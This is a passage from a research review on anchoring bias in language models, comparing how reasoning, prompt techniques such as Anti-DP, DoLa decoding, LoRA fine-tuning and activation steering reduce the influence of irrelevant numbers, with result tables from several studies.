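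Kraishan's study may also underestimate the effect of reasoning if its models reasoned in their visible answers. The study counted hidden reasoning tokens, but a model with its reasoning switched off can still reason in the answer itself. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) found that 29 open models wrote long answers a third of the time after being told to show no working. For the most accurate model, chain-of-thought added 2.7 points over the answers it gave when asked to respond directly, but 16.0 points over the answers it gave when forced to respond directly.

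Adding a line to the prompt that asked models to restate every number before answering lowered the anchoring score by 0.015. The score fell on all five items, but the drop wasn't quite significant (p = .057), and DeepSeek-V3's score rose. Even if the effect is real, it removes only about 9% of the anchoring. Kraishan contrasts this with longer reasoning, which failed to reduce anchoring, but doesn't test whether the two effects differ.

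### Why do other studies favour reasoning models?

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, the SynAnchors study, is more favourable to reasoning. Yiming Huang and colleagues sampled 100 answers per condition and counted a question as anchored if the effect was statistically significant and above a minimum size. Qwen3-235B was anchored on 22.0% of questions and DeepSeek-R1 on 25.0%, compared with 27.3% for GPT-4o and 34.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Takenami and colleagues also found that two reasoning models, o1 and QwQ, were less susceptible to anchoring as buyers.

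Neither study isolates the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in size and training. DeepSeek-R1's advantage over GPT-4o is only about two questions in a hundred. Kraishan's pairs are a better comparison, especially those for Claude and GPT-5.1, where both members of the pair have the same weights.

The tasks also differ. SynAnchors consists mostly of factual questions, such as how many trees are in the Amazon rainforest, and a model can reason from related facts to an estimate. Some of its anchors are also obviously irrelevant. Qwen3 was anchored on 5% of the questions with irrelevant numbers, against 33% of those where it first had to judge whether the answer was above or below the anchor. Malberg30k's anchoring items involve decisions with no correct answer, such as how to allocate a budget. A model may reasonably treat the number as a hint, so more reasoning won't necessarily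 reduce the number's influence.

### Seven mitigation tests on SynAnchors

Yiming Huang and colleagues also tested ways to reduce anchoring in two small models. The table shows the percentage of questions that remained anchored. "Comparison" questions ask whether the answer is above or below the anchor, and "irrelevant" questions follow an unrelated number.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, comparison | Llama-3.1-8B, irrelevant | Qwen2.5-7B, comparison | Qwen2.5-7B, irrelevant |
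|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 29.0 | 43.3 | 35.0 |
| "Think carefully" | 38.3 | 34.3 | 46.7 | 37.5 |
| Background knowledge | 43.3 | 62.2 | 38.3 | 42.5 |
| Rethink the answer | 36.7 | 41.0 | 55.0 | 37.5 |
| DoLa, low layers | 36.7 | 38.9 | 43.3 | 35.0 |
| DoLa, high layers | 38.3 | 38.9 | 40.0 | 35.0 |
| Anti-DP | 19.0 | 33.3 | 34.5 | 50.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 38.3 | 25.0 | 43.3 | 27.5 |

Anti-DP, short for "anti-dual-process", produced the largest reduction in anchoring. It asks the model how it would judge the question without a reference value, gives it up to 128 tokens to reason, and then requests a final answer. In Llama, this halved the share of comparison questions that showed anchoring. Simply asking the models to rethink their answers did little for Llama and made Qwen worse, so the extra turn alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

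On irrelevant numbers, however, Anti-DP raised the share of questions counted as anchored in both models. This may be partly due to the measure. Yiming Huang and colleagues count these questions as anchored if answers with and without the anchor differ significantly and the average change exceeds 20% in either direction. Two answers to the same question could be 100 and 130 by chance, which is already a 30% change, so a method that makes answers more variable can push a question over the 20% threshold. A slight consistent shift is then enough for the question to count as anchored. Background knowledge can cause a similar problem by changing the answer for good reasons, and it often supplies another number, such as the 27.8 million households in the UK.

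DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces point in a different direction from Kraishan's restatement test. The model mentioned the anchor less often on questions where it wasn't anchored. This doesn't establish that models should avoid discussing the number, because a strong anchor could cause both the mention and the biased answer. Kraishan changed the prompt and observed the result, which is a better test of cause, although the effect was tiny.

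Asking for reasoning can also make other biases worse. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated position bias in four small models, on a scale where 0 means no preference. Chain-of-thought moved the estimate further from 0 in all four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.17 to 2.63.

### Fine-tuning

The fine-tuning row in the table shows results for LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Yiming Huang and colleagues trained each model for three passes on its own unbiased conversations. On questions with irrelevant numbers, the anchored share fell by 4 points in Llama and by 7.5 points, or three questions out of 40, in Qwen. Results on comparison questions didn't improve.

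These figures may understate the effect because, according to the paper's appendix, the final score includes the training questions with their original results. If half the questions were used for training, a 10-point improvement on new questions would appear as 5 points. However, a note to the results table describes the scores as coming from test questions only.

The choice of training data may matter more. If the unbiased conversations contained no anchors, the models were not trained to ignore them. It would be more direct to train a model to respond to an anchored question with the answer it gives without the anchor. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) does something similar for a related bias, the tendency to extrapolate recent trends too far, by training Qwen3-32B to produce rational forecasts. Those forecasts are correct targets, whereas a model's unanchored estimate of an obscure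 fact may be wrong.

Yiming Huang and colleagues don't report benchmark scores after fine-tuning, so the side effects of the fine-tuning are unknown. They could be serious, given that the fine-tuned model's MMLU score fell almost to chance in Siddique and colleagues' work on stereotypes.

### How does steering compare?

| Method | Access needed | Measured effect on anchoring | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
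| Instruction to ignore the anchor | Prompt | None | A few tokens | 12 questions, two models |
| High and low anchors together | Prompt and a suitable second number | Restored the unanchored answer on 8 of 12 questions | Fails if both anchors are on one side | One model |
| Restating the numbers | Prompt | About 9% smaller, not significant | One line and a longer answer | Five items, seven models |
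| Anti-DP | Prompt and an extra turn | 9 to 19 points fewer comparison questions anchored, but 4 to 15 points more with irrelevant numbers | Up to 128 reasoning tokens | 100 questions, two small models |
| Longer reasoning | A reasoning model | No reliable change | Hundreds or thousands of tokens | Five items, four reasoning models |
| Fine-tuning | Weights or a training service | 0 to 7.5 points fewer questions anchored | Training, with unmeasured side effects | 100 questions, two small models |
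| Steering | Activations | No separate result | Up to 19 benchmark points in CogBias | No test on anchoring alone |

Prompts are the sensible first thing to try, mainly because they are easy to apply and undo and can be used with proprietary models. Anti-DP is the most promising prompt when the anchor is a suggested value for the quantity being estimated. But the evidence for it comes from two small models, and a developer should check that it doesn't make answers less accurate.

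CogBias tested both prompting and steering on Judgment questions from Malberg30k, but its results don't show which is better because the two experiments used different instructions and measures, and anchoring was only one of 30 bias types. DoLa can be compared with prompting more directly because it was tested on the same anchoring questions. As the model generates an answer, DoLa contrasts the predictions of an earlier layer with those of the last. It never lowered the anchored share by more than about 3 points. But DoLa doesn't add a learned bias direction, so its weak results are little evidence of how well steering would work.

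Comparisons on other tasks are mixed. On belief bias, Maraia and colleagues found that fine-tuning slightly outperformed their steering method in English, with bias-penalised accuracy of 98.6 against 95.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 98.8 against 98.3 for Gemma-2-9B. Chain-of-thought did worse than either. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained steering methods to imitate the effect of a prompt. These methods compared well with prompting for personas and on AxBench, a benchmark of steering towards concepts, but prompting was better for complex instructions. "Ignore this number" is a simple instruction, but following it may require a different correction for each question, so neither result is a safe guide to anchoring.
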